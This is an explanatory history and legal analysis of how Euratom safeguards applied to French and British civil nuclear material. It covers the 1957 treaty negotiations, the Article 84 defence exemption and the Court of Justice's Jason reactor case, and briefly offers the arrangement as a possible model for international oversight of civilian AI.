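# Euratom safeguards on French and British civil nuclear material and the defence exemption

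## Civil and military nuclear material and who inspects it

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, promotes and supervises civil nuclear energy in Europe. Six countries founded it by treaty in 1957, and its members today are the 27 states of the European Union. Its safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance used to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material from its declared use. Inspectors from the European Commission, the EU's executive, visit enrichment plants, fuel factories, reactors and stores across the Union.

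France and Britain both build nuclear weapons, and both have let in Euratom inspectors. France came under the Euratom Treaty in 1958, two years before its first nuclear test. Britain joined in 1973, two decades after its own first test, and stayed under Euratom safeguards until the end of 2020. In both countries, the European Commission inspected civil material, while the treaty's defence exemption kept the weapons programme outside inspection. This arrangement is a possible model for artificial intelligence (AI), because the states that lead in AI might accept international oversight of civil systems more readily if their military systems were exempt.

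### Uranium and plutonium

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, with about 0.7% uranium-235, a lighter isotope (a variety of the same element) whose atoms split easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to between 3 and 5% for most power reactors and roughly 90% for weapons grade. In a report on Iran's stockpile, Al-Monitor (2026) described 60% as a short step from weapons grade.

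The step from reactor fuel to bomb material is short because most of the unwanted uranium has already been removed. In natural uranium, one kilogram of uranium-235 is mixed into about 143 kg of uranium. Enriching it to 4%, enough for a power station, reduces the total to 25 kg. At 60% the total is 1.7 kg, and at 90% it is 1.1 kg. Ignoring losses, a plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore removed 118 of the 142 kg that a bomb-maker would want removed. The operator can remove the rest by feeding the product back into the same kind of machine.

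Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when an atom of uranium-238 captures a neutron and then decays twice to become plutonium-239. Any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel makes some. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and chemically separates the plutonium from the radioactive waste. The owner can then mix the plutonium with uranium to make new reactor fuel, called mixed oxide (MOX), or turn it into metal for a weapon. Weapon designers prefer plutonium from fuel that left the reactor early, because it contains less of the heavier isotopes, but this difference matters little for safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the worldwide safeguards inspectorate in Vienna, classes almost all plutonium as "direct use" material, which can go into an explosive without further enrichment or irradiation. Uranium enriched to 20% or more, which the agency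 calls high enriched, is in the same class.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary also defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It defines "conversion time" as the estimated time needed to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for such an explosive.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
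|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| The same materials as pure compounds, or in fresh MOX fuel | as above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

The times are based on assuming that the processing plants already exist and that the other parts of the weapon have been built and tested. This is deliberately cautious for most countries, but it was a fair description of France and Britain once they had arsenals.

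### What safeguards check

An inspector therefore learns little from a plant's stated purpose. The same enrichment or reprocessing plant can supply a power company or a weapons laboratory, and the difference lies in where the uranium and plutonium go next. Inspectors who watched only buildings would lose track of the material when it left each site. On its way to a power station, uranium passes through a mine, a conversion plant, an enrichment plant and a fuel factory, often in several countries, and after the reactor it goes to a store or to reprocessing.

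Inspectors keep track of nuclear material much as auditors keep track of money. Operators divide their sites into areas and record what enters and leaves each one, which shows how much material should be there. They periodically measure what is actually there, and the difference between the two figures is the "material unaccounted for". It is seldom exactly zero in plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, because every measurement has an error and some material clings to pipes and filters. Someone could therefore take a little at a time and hide the loss within the error, which the IAEA's glossary lists among the methods of concealment. Inspectors compare the operator's records with each other and with the physical stock, take their own samples and measurements, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.

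Inspectors want to know how a plant is built and what it can do, as well as what is in its stores, because an operator could also produce nuclear material without recording it. In one of the IAEA's examples, an operator puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor and later removes it, now containing plutonium.

Iran is a current example of inspectors losing track of nuclear material. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later, Al-Monitor reported that IAEA inspectors had not been able to return to the sites and that Iran had not told the agency what had happened to its enriched uranium, including the part enriched to 60%. Knowing where the buildings are does not establish what happened to the uranium, and the longer inspectors go without seeing it, the harder it is to account for it again.

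Safeguards are distinct from nuclear safety, which aims to prevent accidents, and physical protection, which uses measures such as guards and fences to prevent theft. A plant can do well at both while its owner secretly moves plutonium to a weapons programme. Safeguards exist to address this risk, though they do not physically prevent it. The IAEA claims only that the risk of early detection deters states, and it acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible.

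### Euratom and the IAEA

Euratom's founders mainly wanted energy. They tasked the Community with creating conditions for the rapid growth of nuclear industries, and gave it a common market in nuclear materials, formal ownership of plutonium and enriched uranium, and powers of inspection. Euratom is still a separate legal entity, but it shares its institutions with the EU, and the Commission's energy department carries out the inspections.

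Article 77 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nuclear material in the member states is not diverted from the uses its users have declared. The Commission must also see that members keep any safeguards promises the Community has made to outside suppliers and organisations. The first duty concerns whether material is used as declared, and does not mention peaceful use.

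The Euratom Treaty does not distinguish between members with nuclear weapons and members without them. For that reason, Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, does not consider it a classical non-proliferation instrument (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114*, 2026). In the same article, she says the main goal of Euratom safeguards is to ensure that material serves only civilian purposes. That is accurate for most members, but it goes beyond the wording of Article 77, and the difference matters for France and Britain.

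The IAEA also dates from 1957, but its inspectors can work in a state only if it has an agreement with the agency. Most states sign one because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises never to acquire nuclear weapons.

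Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection. Each must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, inside or outside a nuclear plant, according to the text published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). In mid-2025 the IAEA counted only three such states that had not yet brought the necessary agreement into force. Guinea and Somalia did so in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

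Article III places no such duty on the five nuclear-weapon states. Each has instead made a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists civil plants of its choice and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in all five states under these agreements.

In France, Euratom safeguards cover all civil nuclear material, while IAEA inspections reach only certain civil installations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin. Euratom safeguards also apply earlier. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) includes ores in its definition of "nuclear material", whereas the main IAEA procedures begin only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Britain was in the same position as France while it was a Euratom member. According to the UK government's *Nuclear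 Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018), published as the country prepared to leave, all member states, including Britain, submitted their civil material and facilities to the Commission's inspectors.

Euratom and IAEA safeguards also differ in their legal basis. Euratom's rules are law inside the member states. Plant operators report directly to the Commission, and their government has no right to intervene. If someone blocks an inspection, the Commission can go to the EU's Court of Justice. No court has jurisdiction over a safeguards dispute between the IAEA and a state. Their agreements provide for arbitration, but nobody has used it yet. Mildenstein considers this a major weakness of the IAEA system. She works for Euratom's inspectorate, but the legal facts she relies on are clear.

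The IAEA's inspectors work across the world, while the Commission's work only in Euratom member states. The IAEA also looks for secret activities in states that have promised to have none. The Commission's inspectors concentrate on checking whether declared material and plants match the declarations, and they do not routinely use methods such as environmental sampling that could reveal an undeclared plant.

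### The main dates

- **25 March 1957:** Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands sign the Euratom Treaty in Rome.
- **1 January 1958:** The treaty takes effect.
- **1 January 1973:** Britain joins Euratom.
- **1978:** Britain's safeguards agreement with Euratom and the IAEA takes effect. In July, France signs one of its own.
- **12 September 1981:** The French agreement takes effect.
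- **End of 2020:** Euratom safeguards cease to apply in Britain, eleven months after it formally left.
- **6 July 2025:** A new Commission regulation replaces the safeguards rules of 2005. France is now the only member with nuclear weapons.

### Why the two cases are puzzling

Inspectors work in Germany or Italy partly to give early warning of a bomb. That purpose does not apply in a country that openly has nuclear weapons. The Commission could account for every gram of civil plutonium in France without making the French arsenal any smaller, and it could not stop France from producing more plutonium in military plants. Inspection still places real burdens on the state, because foreign officials enter its most sensitive factories and read the operators' records, and the Commission can punish companies that break the rules.

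France and Britain accepted binding supervision of all their civil nuclear material by a body in which other states have a say, though neither had to. The NPT did not exist when the Euratom Treaty was signed in 1957, and it later exempted both countries from mandatory safeguards. France helped to write the Euratom Treaty and could have insisted on one without inspectors or declined to join. Britain stayed out for fifteen years. The United States, Russia and China, where the IAEA inspects only plants that each government has chosen to list, have never accepted anything comparable.

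France and Britain could accept Euratom inspection of their civil nuclear material because the defence exemption meant neither had to open its weapons work to inspectors. France also had reasons to want inspection in 1957, including the prospect of obtaining American uranium, which came with conditions on its use, and the wish to keep West Germany from building a bomb.

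## Why France accepted inspection in 1957

In 1955 the French nuclear programme was about a tenth the size of Britain's and a hundredth the size of America's, according to Skogmar's *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957* (1999). France had its own uranium and was building reactors that would turn some of it into plutonium, but it could not enrich uranium. The United States enriched uranium in plants that used about 12% of the country's electricity, and kept the technology secret.

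French ministers had already begun to think about a bomb. According to Segers's *Zwischen Pax Americana und Pakt Atomica*, Prime Minister Pierre Mendès-France told a secret meeting on 26 December 1954 that the world was divided between the atomic powers and the others, and that France should join the atomic powers quickly. Mendès-France fell from office before his cabinet reached a final decision, but the state atomic agency, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), continued its military studies. It also asked Britain to help it build an enrichment plant, but the British had to refuse in February 1955 because Washington objected. The CEA had until then resisted the idea of a European atomic community, which threatened its independence. After the British refusal it dropped its resistance, and in April the French cabinet backed the plan.

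### What France hoped to get

French officials thought an enrichment plant was too expensive for France alone and hoped the other members would help pay for one. According to Deschamps in *Euratom and France's military plans*, the CEA's managers and most French politicians also expected the Community to pay part of the cost of civil research and power stations, which would free French money for weapons.

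France also wanted an assured supply of uranium. Together the United States and Britain controlled most of the uranium outside the Soviet bloc, including the output of the Belgian Congo. French negotiators therefore proposed giving Euratom a monopoly on buying and selling nuclear material in the Community. They presented this as a guarantee of fair access, but France's main purpose was to obtain cheap material for its own plants and to stop West Germany from developing an independent nuclear industry, according to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, an account from a Luxembourg research centre on European integration.

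West Germany was a new worry for France. The occupying powers had forbidden it any significant nuclear activity, but the Paris Agreements of 1954, which restored its sovereignty and brought it into NATO, ended that ban. In exchange, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on West German soil. Skogmar points out that the promise did not cover production abroad, and that Adenauer had invoked the legal doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from its undertakings. An internal French Foreign Ministry note of April 1955, which Segers quotes, recommended a European association partly because it would prevent Germany from pursuing atomic energy on its own.

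The French disagreed about the bomb. Jean Monnet, who had just led the European Coal and Steel Community, wanted a purely peaceful Euratom in which all members had equal rights, so that neither France nor West Germany would have nuclear weapons under national control. His campaign alarmed the armed forces. The defence minister, Billotte (1956), warned in *Letter from Pierre Gaston Billotte to Edgar Faure (Paris, 24 January 1956)* that France would be restricting itself while the Americans, British and Soviets went on making weapons. He added that it would also lose the advantage over West Germany that it had won in the Paris Agreements. If France gave up the bomb and later changed its mind, he argued, nobody would have grounds for stopping the Germans from doing the same. A week later a new prime minister, the Socialist Guy Mollet, sided with Monnet and renounced a French weapon, but he soon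 retreated from that position.

### The West German objection

The six future members had begun work in June 1955 on Euratom and a general common market, the European Economic Community. France cared most about Euratom. Many in France doubted that French industry could survive open competition, and the French government wanted to settle the atomic treaty first and leave the market for later. West Germany and the Benelux countries cared more about the market, so West Germany insisted on linking the two. At Venice in May 1956 the six foreign ministers agreed to negotiate both treaties together, which meant that France could not have Euratom without conceding something on the common market.

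Adenauer supported Euratom, mainly for the sake of relations with France, but much of his cabinet did not. Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister, opposed the supply monopoly as state control of industry. Franz Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic affairs, preferred to work with the Americans and British. He told officials in Washington that without Britain, Euratom would consist of five blind men and one half-blind man, by which he meant France. Only France and Belgium had known uranium deposits, so the other members also feared that a monopoly would leave them dependent on those two.

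Bonn also argued that safeguards could be fully effective only if Euratom inspected military as well as civil plants. It suspected that the French would use the Community to study German technology while keeping their own work secret by calling it military. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) records that the Dutch, too, objected to a separate French military programme.

The Germans were right about the accounting, since the records of French nuclear material would be incomplete. But equal treatment could mean either that neither country had a bomb or that both could have one. Monnet and the German Social Democrats wanted the first. According to Skogmar, Strauss admitted in private that he wanted to keep the option open for West Germany. American diplomats warned the Six that privileging France would sooner or later lead the Germans to demand release from their own ban.

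### The American conditions

The United States did not take part in the negotiations, but it had the enriched uranium. In February 1956 President Eisenhower offered 20,000 kg of uranium-235 for research and power stations abroad. By the IAEA's present yardstick of 25 kg per bomb, that would be enough for 800 bombs if the buyers enriched it far enough, so who would watch over it was a serious question.

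The United States already had bilateral agreements with individual countries, which gave it the right to check that the buyer used the material peacefully and barred the buyer from passing it on without permission. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was willing to consider more generous terms for Euratom because he thought that one large, responsible organisation would be easier to deal with than many national programmes. He also wanted to bind West Germany to the West, which Skogmar considers the most important American motive.

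In late May 1956, just before the Venice conference, the State Department sent its terms to the capitals of the Six. A community with real common authority could expect substantially more American help than its members could obtain separately. The one firm condition was that Euratom have as complete authority over the fuel as if it owned it, though actual ownership was not required. The department also objected to a clause in the draft that would have let members buy fuel elsewhere in some circumstances.

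American officials refused to share enrichment technology. They feared it would help the French make weapons and did not want to give up their near-monopoly. The refusal set back the French plan for a joint enrichment plant, and the American offer of enriched uranium made such a plant look like a waste of money.

The State Department would have liked France to give up the bomb, but it did not make this a condition. The American ambassador in Paris, Douglas Dillon, had warned in February that any hint of American support for renunciation would provoke widespread protest and defeat Euratom. American pressure had already failed two years earlier, when the French parliament rejected the European Defence Community, a plan for a joint army. It did so in part because influential people believed the plan would prevent France from building a bomb.

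### Spaak's moratorium and the vote of July 1956

Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister who chaired the talks, proposed a compromise on weapons under which members would make and test none for five years, after which Euratom would vote on whether they could resume. Deschamps dates this to May 1955, which cannot be right because the conference that launched the negotiations did not meet until June. Segers dates Spaak's letter to 26 April 1956, just after his committee had finished its report, and French ministers were still arguing about the proposal that summer.

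On paper, the moratorium hardly constrained France. Christian Pineau, the foreign minister, had suggested one in February because France expected to need about five years to build and test a bomb anyway. In March the new defence minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, had been prepared to forgo manufacture, though not research, until the end of 1958. By June he had changed his mind, and in *Note from Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury to Christian Pineau (Paris, 22 June 1956)* he argued that even a temporary ban was dangerous (Bourgès-Maunoury, 1956).

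His main fear was about supply. A recent agreement to buy American uranium-235, and the drafts for what became the IAEA, had convinced him that the great powers meant to keep their monopoly on weapons by controlling raw materials and the use of fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction). "Temporary renunciation is likely to be irreversible," he wrote. If France renounced the bomb for a few years and took all its material through a non-military Euratom, it would be legally free to build one when the moratorium ended, but all its enriched uranium would come either from the United States, with strict conditions, or from a joint European plant reserved for peaceful use. It would also have lost several years in building a plant of its own, just as it was about to open a pilot plant in January 1957.

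He therefore asked Pineau for a treaty that let France make weapons whenever it wished, using any ore or fuel, including what it got through Euratom. If the partners would not allow military use of material from joint plants, he wanted France at least to keep the right to set up its own unrestricted production chain. This note hardly mentions inspectors. The defence ministry was more worried about running out of material it could legally use in a bomb.

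The National Assembly debated Euratom from 5 to 11 July. The government reduced the moratorium to a promise not to test for four or five years, during which domestic work could continue. Mollet assured deputies that Euratom would not obstruct the military programme, since France would hold no test before January 1961. According to Ozga, the government also told the Assembly that Euratom would never control more than 20% of the French nuclear programme. That figure is hard to reconcile with inspection of all civil material unless ministers expected most of the programme to count as military. The Assembly voted in favour by 332 to 181.

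That majority included both opponents and supporters of the bomb. The opponents voted for a European institution, and the supporters voted for one that Mollet had assured them would not interfere with the bomb. Segers judges that, after the vote, the treaty no longer needed a moratorium clause.

### What the defence ministry was willing to declare

By October 1956 the French delegation was proposing to leave military matters out of the treaty. The defence minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, thought this a mistake, although it looked like the safest course for the bomb. In *Lettre de Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury à Guy Mollet (Paris, 10 octobre 1956)*, he pointed out that military work touched nearly every chapter, from supply and patents to safeguards and health protection. If the treaty did not deal with it, military clauses would have to be negotiated later, which would reopen the civil clauses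 that the Six had settled with difficulty. He wanted the treaty to contain either general rules that did not hinder military work or explicit exceptions for it.

On safeguards, he said France would declare how much fissile material it used for military purposes and any depleted material it returned to the civil economy. It would not accept inspection of how it processed that material, because inspection could reveal how the weapons were made. Article 84 later set the limit of inspection at a similar point, where special processing for defence begins.

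He took the same approach to health and safety. France would follow the common standards in its military plants but would do the checking itself. It would also accept common rules on radioactive discharges into air, water and soil, provided any outside inspectors stayed off military sites. On patents and research, it would keep purely military knowledge secret but would share some secret knowledge with peaceful uses in return for payment and security guarantees.

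Bourgès-Maunoury also begged Mollet not to commit himself on the date of the first test, which he expected in late 1959 or early 1960. Mollet had already told parliament there would be no test before January 1961. France exploded its first bomb on 13 February 1960.

### Suez and the November package

The negotiations stalled in October 1956. The foreign ministers of the Six met in Paris on the 20th and 21st and failed to reach a deal, mainly because France and West Germany disagreed about the Common Market. Mollet and Adenauer arranged to meet on 6 November.

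Adenauer and Mollet met in Paris during the Suez crisis. British and French troops had landed in Egypt to retake the Suez Canal, which the Egyptian government had nationalised. The Soviet Union had sent letters threatening Britain and France with attack, and the United States refused to support them. Adenauer learned of the letters on the overnight train to Paris. According to Segers, the French government seriously expected a rocket attack on the city, and Adenauer, already worried by reports that Washington planned to withdraw troops from Europe, told Mollet that the Europeans must unite "contre l'Amérique". In the afternoon the British prime minister rang to say that he had accepted a ceasefire. Adenauer advised Mollet to do the same, then said it was time to make Europe. Shortly afterwards the two men approved, without objection, compromises that their officials had drafted.

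Suez gave both leaders a strong reason to close a deal that was already taking shape. Adenauer had told the American ambassador on 30 October that he was ready to make concessions on Euratom, and his cabinet had accepted a supply monopoly, with conditions, before he boarded the train.

The leaders did not settle everything that day. The table includes points that remained open until February 1957.

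| Issue | French aim | West German aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Freedom to build them | No special rights for France | No ban; France could continue research towards a test |
| Inspection | None in defence plants | Military plants included | Defence exempt |
| Supply | Euratom monopoly | Freedom to buy elsewhere | Monopoly, with exceptions for shortages and excessive prices |
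| Ownership | Euratom | Private owners | Euratom for plutonium and enriched uranium, with full rights of use for the holders |
| Enrichment | A plant with shared costs | No commitment to pay | No plant agreed |
| Common Market | Euratom first; similar social costs for employers in all six countries | Both treaties together | Both together; similar social costs accepted in principle |

France did not get the European enrichment plant that had first drawn the CEA to Euratom. In November the American Atomic Energy Commission published low export prices for enriched uranium, which further weakened the case for a European plant. France decided to build its own, at great expense. But it got almost exactly the defence exemption it wanted. At the November meeting, Adenauer had already softened his demand for inspection of all plants. In January 1957, by Deschamps's account, he accepted that Euratom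 would not supervise fissile material in plants that served a member's national defence.

Deschamps attributes this concession to Adenauer's determination to get the Common Market. Segers points to Adenauer's distrust of Washington and his own interest in nuclear weapons. On 5 October 1956 Adenauer told his cabinet that he wanted to use Euratom to gain, as fast as possible, the ability to make nuclear weapons. He was replying to Strauss, who had just called Euratom more of a sacrifice than an advantage, so he may have chosen the argument most likely to win Strauss over. The two explanations are compatible. American diplomats in Bonn reported in January 1957 that the Germans still did not believe the supply monopoly was in their interest, and had agreed to it for the sake of Western unity.

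In Washington in February 1957, Spaak called the decision to allow military uses "unfortunate but politically indispensable", because the moderate right in France would not otherwise have supported Euratom.

### A choice between inspectors

The last big dispute, over ownership, reveals a French reason for wanting inspection that had little to do with West Germany. A week after the summit, *Telegram from Maurice Faure to Maurice Couve de Murville (13 November 1956)* (Faure, 1956) brought the French embassy in Bonn a personal message from Mollet to Adenauer. Mollet wrote that Suez had shown how risky it was to depend on Middle Eastern oil, and that Europe would need a great deal of American fissile material to develop atomic energy quickly. That material would be subject to inspection, either by Americans or by the planned UN agency, in which the Soviet Union and Arab and Asian countries would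 take part. Mollet thought Europeans would find either arrangement increasingly hard to accept.

Mollet wanted Euratom to exercise control instead. He argued that Washington would hand over control only if Euratom owned the fissile material under the same rules that applied in the United States and Britain. Users could own ores and unenriched material. Adenauer took two months to answer, and then suggested that the Six try to persuade the Americans that legal ownership did not matter. When Spaak raised the question in Washington in February, American officials said they preferred common ownership but had never made it an absolute condition. Their position had softened since the previous May. Adenauer nevertheless gave way at a summit in Paris on 19 and 20 February, and the settlement was close to what Mollet had proposed.

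France was therefore choosing between inspectors for its imported fuel. It could buy American uranium under American supervision or under that of a body in which it had a vote. Ozga argues that the negotiators modelled Euratom's controls partly on American ones, including inspection at any time and place, to convince Washington that they were strict enough. Washington was convinced, and in the agreement that followed the treaty it let Euratom carry out its own checks on American material. Skogmar says this was the only time the United States accepted self-inspection of this kind.

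This argument explains less about French uranium. France could have mined it, used it in its own reactors and kept the plutonium without any outside inspection. It accepted safeguards on that material as well because of what it received from its neighbours in return.

### Who could look at whom

Skogmar describes the result as unequal rights of inspection. France could look into all of West Germany's nuclear industry, but West Germany could look into only the part of the French industry that France classed as civil. The inspectors worked for the Community, so this description is simplified, but it captures what Adenauer had conceded. France could shelter more plants from inspection by enlarging its defence sector, which West Germany could not do because it had no such sector.

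On 15 March 1960 the French foreign minister, Couve de Murville, who as ambassador in Bonn had received Mollet's message for Adenauer, wrote to Prime Minister Michel Debré about revising the Euratom Treaty. He warned against removing the controls on raw uranium, thorium and enriched uranium. Without them, France would have to either abandon the idea of enforcing West Germany's promise not to make atomic weapons or support equivalent controls under the Western European Union, the defence organisation that had grown out of the Paris Agreements. He feared that those controls would interfere with France's own weapons. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, summarises the letter beside another paper from that month, Couve de Murville (1960), in *Reflections on France's isolated pursuit of the constitution of an autonomous "deterrent"*.

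The defence exemption protected the French bomb and also made Euratom a better way to watch West Germany than the alternative, because France could support strict controls there without exposing its own arsenal to them. The letter is good evidence of why France kept Euratom's safeguards after it had tested a bomb, but weaker evidence of what ministers thought in 1957, when a different government was in power. The Foreign Ministry's note of April 1955 does show, however, that the idea was not new.

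### Integration, West Germany or the bomb

Historians disagree about what Euratom was for. Skogmar sees it, in the long run, mainly as a way to keep West Germany without nuclear weapons until it joined the NPT, and only secondarily as a step in European integration. Euratom's economic programme achieved little and parts of its supply system were no longer applied, but the safeguards survived.

France seems to have wanted to control how close West Germany came to the bomb, rather than only to keep it away. In September 1956 the head of the French negotiating team told Adenauer that the Paris Agreements forbade West Germany to produce nuclear weapons but not to possess them, and that it might have to be equipped with them if the political situation required it. In January 1957 the French and West German defence ministers signed an agreement on military cooperation, and by April 1958 the two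 countries and Italy had agreed to build an enrichment plant together. A government intent only on keeping the Germans away from the bomb would not have done this. Charles de Gaulle broke off the nuclear talks after he returned to power in 1958. With joint weapons work no longer an option, supervision was probably the only means of control France had left.

Another possibility, raised in the subtitle of Andreini's *EURATOM* (2000), is that France saw the Community as a means of acquiring a nuclear deterrent. Some French officials certainly hoped it would be. But Euratom would have been poor cover for a bomb, since ministers discussed the weapon in parliament and Adenauer had known since 1955 that France was preparing a military programme. The treaty also paid for little of that programme. The military work had started before the negotiations, the joint enrichment plant was never built, and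 the defence ministry spent most of 1956 trying to stop Euratom from obstructing the work. The French negotiators succeeded in preserving the option of building a bomb.

European integration explains the behaviour of the other five states better than that of France. They disliked the exemption but accepted it because they wanted the Common Market or feared another failure like that of the European Defence Community. Washington accepted it for much the same reason. In France, integration mattered to Monnet and to many of the deputies who voted for Euratom in July 1956, and Mollet might have had no majority without them. But France rejected Monnet's version, the most integrationist, which would have ended the national weapons programme. The Assembly had rejected the defence treaty in 1954, when many believed that it would rule out a French bomb, and it approved Euratom after the prime minister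 had promised that Euratom would not. Other things had changed in those two years, above all the settlement on German rearmament, so the different outcomes cannot be attributed to the bomb alone. Still, France appears never to have put integration ahead of the bomb during the negotiations.

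## What the defence exemption covers

The exemption that France won in 1957 is a single sentence at the end of Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty. Read literally, it exempts material for weapons only in the last stages of production and does not mention plants. The Court of Justice and the Commission's regulations have since excluded much more military work from safeguards.

### Declared use

Under Article 77(a), inspectors check whether nuclear material has been diverted from its "intended uses as declared by the users", in the words of the European Union's consolidated treaty text. A company that declares plutonium as reactor fuel and then sends it to a bomb factory has diverted it. Sending it there would not count as diversion if the company had declared the plutonium for weapons from the start.

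The NPT, by contrast, bans non-nuclear-weapon states from making nuclear weapons, so such a state would be admitting a breach if it declared material to be for a bomb. France could not have signed a treaty with that ban in 1957 without giving up its weapons programme.

Article 77(b) does bring peaceful use into Euratom's rules, by requiring the Commission to enforce the Community's commitments to outside suppliers. Euratom has cooperation agreements on peaceful nuclear energy with nine countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and their terms include non-proliferation commitments, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin. Uranium supplied under a commitment to peaceful use must stay in peaceful use, whatever its holder declares, but uranium that France mined itself came with no such commitment. An owner may therefore be free to send one of two identical drums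 of uranium to the weapons programme but not the other.

### From reactor to warhead

The first paragraph of Article 84 forbids discrimination in safeguards on grounds of the use for which material is intended. Inspectors must therefore treat plutonium meant for a bomb the same as plutonium meant for a power station until the exemption applies. The second paragraph confines inspectors' powers to the aims of the safeguards chapter. The third exempts material "intended to meet defence requirements" while it is being "specially" processed for defence, and after that processing when it is held in a military establishment "in accordance with an operational plan".

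Intention alone is thus not enough. The table follows one batch of plutonium that its owner wants for a weapon from the beginning.

| Stage | Article 84, read literally |
|---|---|
| Fresh uranium fuel goes into a reactor | Inspectors may check it |
| Plutonium forms in the fuel | Inspectors may check it, unless running a reactor for weapons counts as special processing |
| A reprocessing plant separates the plutonium | The same |
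| The plutonium waits in a store as a powder | Inspectors may check it if special processing has not begun |
| A weapons plant turns it into metal and shapes it | Exempt |
| The finished part travels to a military base | Unclear, because processing is over and the part is not yet in a military establishment |
| The warhead is in a military store under an operational plan | Exempt |

The gap during transport looks like loose drafting, since it is unlikely that anyone meant inspectors to check weapons convoys. The doubt about the earlier stages is more serious, because the safeguards chapter does not define "specially processed". Reprocessing uses much the same chemistry whatever the plutonium is for, and Article 78, which requires the Commission to approve the technique, makes no exception for military plants. Both points suggest that special processing starts later, when a weapons plant makes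 metal parts. But an operator who removes fuel from a reactor early, to get plutonium that weapon designers prefer, is also doing something special for defence.

A later judgment gives the wider reading a little support. In 2006 the Court held that "processing" in Article 75, part of the chapter on supply, includes uranium enrichment (Times Higher Education, *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty*, 2006). By analogy, enriching uranium to weapons grade could count as special processing under Article 84. The analogy is weak, though, because the case concerned foreign companies' uranium, not defence.

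On the narrow reading of the exemption, which is close to what the French defence minister had offered in October 1956, inspectors would measure the plutonium until it entered the weapons plant. The Commission would then know roughly how much had gone into the arsenal, even without inspecting any warheads. On the wide reading, a state could keep a military reactor and its reprocessing line out of the accounts altogether.

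### Equal members on paper

Article 84 names no country, so when the treaty took effect in 1958, Luxembourg and West Germany had the same right to the exemption as France. Euratom's rules did not ban any of the six members from making atomic weapons, but West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make them on its soil.

The NPT later supplied one for the members without nuclear weapons. Mildenstein, the Commission lawyer, concludes that in practice only nuclear-weapon states can use the exemption, while all nuclear material in the other member states stays under Euratom safeguards. The Commission's regulations make the same distinction. Södersten (2019), in *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*, notes that the 2005 regulation had a separate chapter for the territories of nuclear-weapon members. Article 39 of the 2025 regulation that replaced it likewise exempts only what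 such a state has assigned to defence.

### Two cases about the Royal Navy

Britain had long held that the whole treaty did not apply to defence activities. When the MP Llew Smith asked in 1994 which defence activities came under the treaty's health and safety chapter, the minister replied "None", according to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. The Commission disagreed, and in September 2001 it rejected an English court's judgment on the question. Hansard (2001) records that the British government noted the Commission's views but kept its own.

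The Court of Justice had never had to settle the matter. In *TJCE*, a commentary in a Spanish law review, Verdú Baeza (2006) finds it surprising that nobody had put the question to the Court so clearly since 1957, despite the controversy over French nuclear tests.

The first case, C-61/03, was about Jason, a reactor that the Ministry of Defence ran from 1962 to 1996 at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London. The ministry used the small, 10-kilowatt reactor to train staff and support research on submarine propulsion. When Britain dismantled it, the Commission asked for general data on the disposal of the radioactive waste. Article 37 requires member states to supply such data so that the Commission can judge whether a disposal plan might contaminate another member state.

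The Commission argued that protecting the public from radiation was a single aim that had to cover every source, including military ones. It could cite a 1991 judgment in which the Court had referred to protecting health against radiation whatever its origin. Britain, with French support, replied that the Euratom treaty covered only civil uses. The two governments pointed to the treaty founding the European Economic Community, which the same six states had signed on the same day and which contains clauses to protect national defence. They argued that the six would hardly have protected their defence interests in that treaty and neglected them in one on nuclear energy, so they must have understood Euratom to exclude military matters entirely.

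In April 2005 the Court agreed with Britain that the treaty does not cover military activities. According to the summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the judges relied mainly on the absence of any clause protecting defence interests, and also on the preamble, which refers to peace and the peaceful development of atomic energy. They added that applying the treaty to military installations and research programmes could compromise essential defence interests.

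The Court had decided against the advice of its Advocate General, Leendert Geelhoed. He had recommended that governments be required to hand over data on military reactors unless essential security interests were at stake, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. He also argued that the treaty must apply to some defence material, because Article 84 exempts defence material only during and after special processing. Södersten writes that after the judgment this exemption "seems to have lost its significance".

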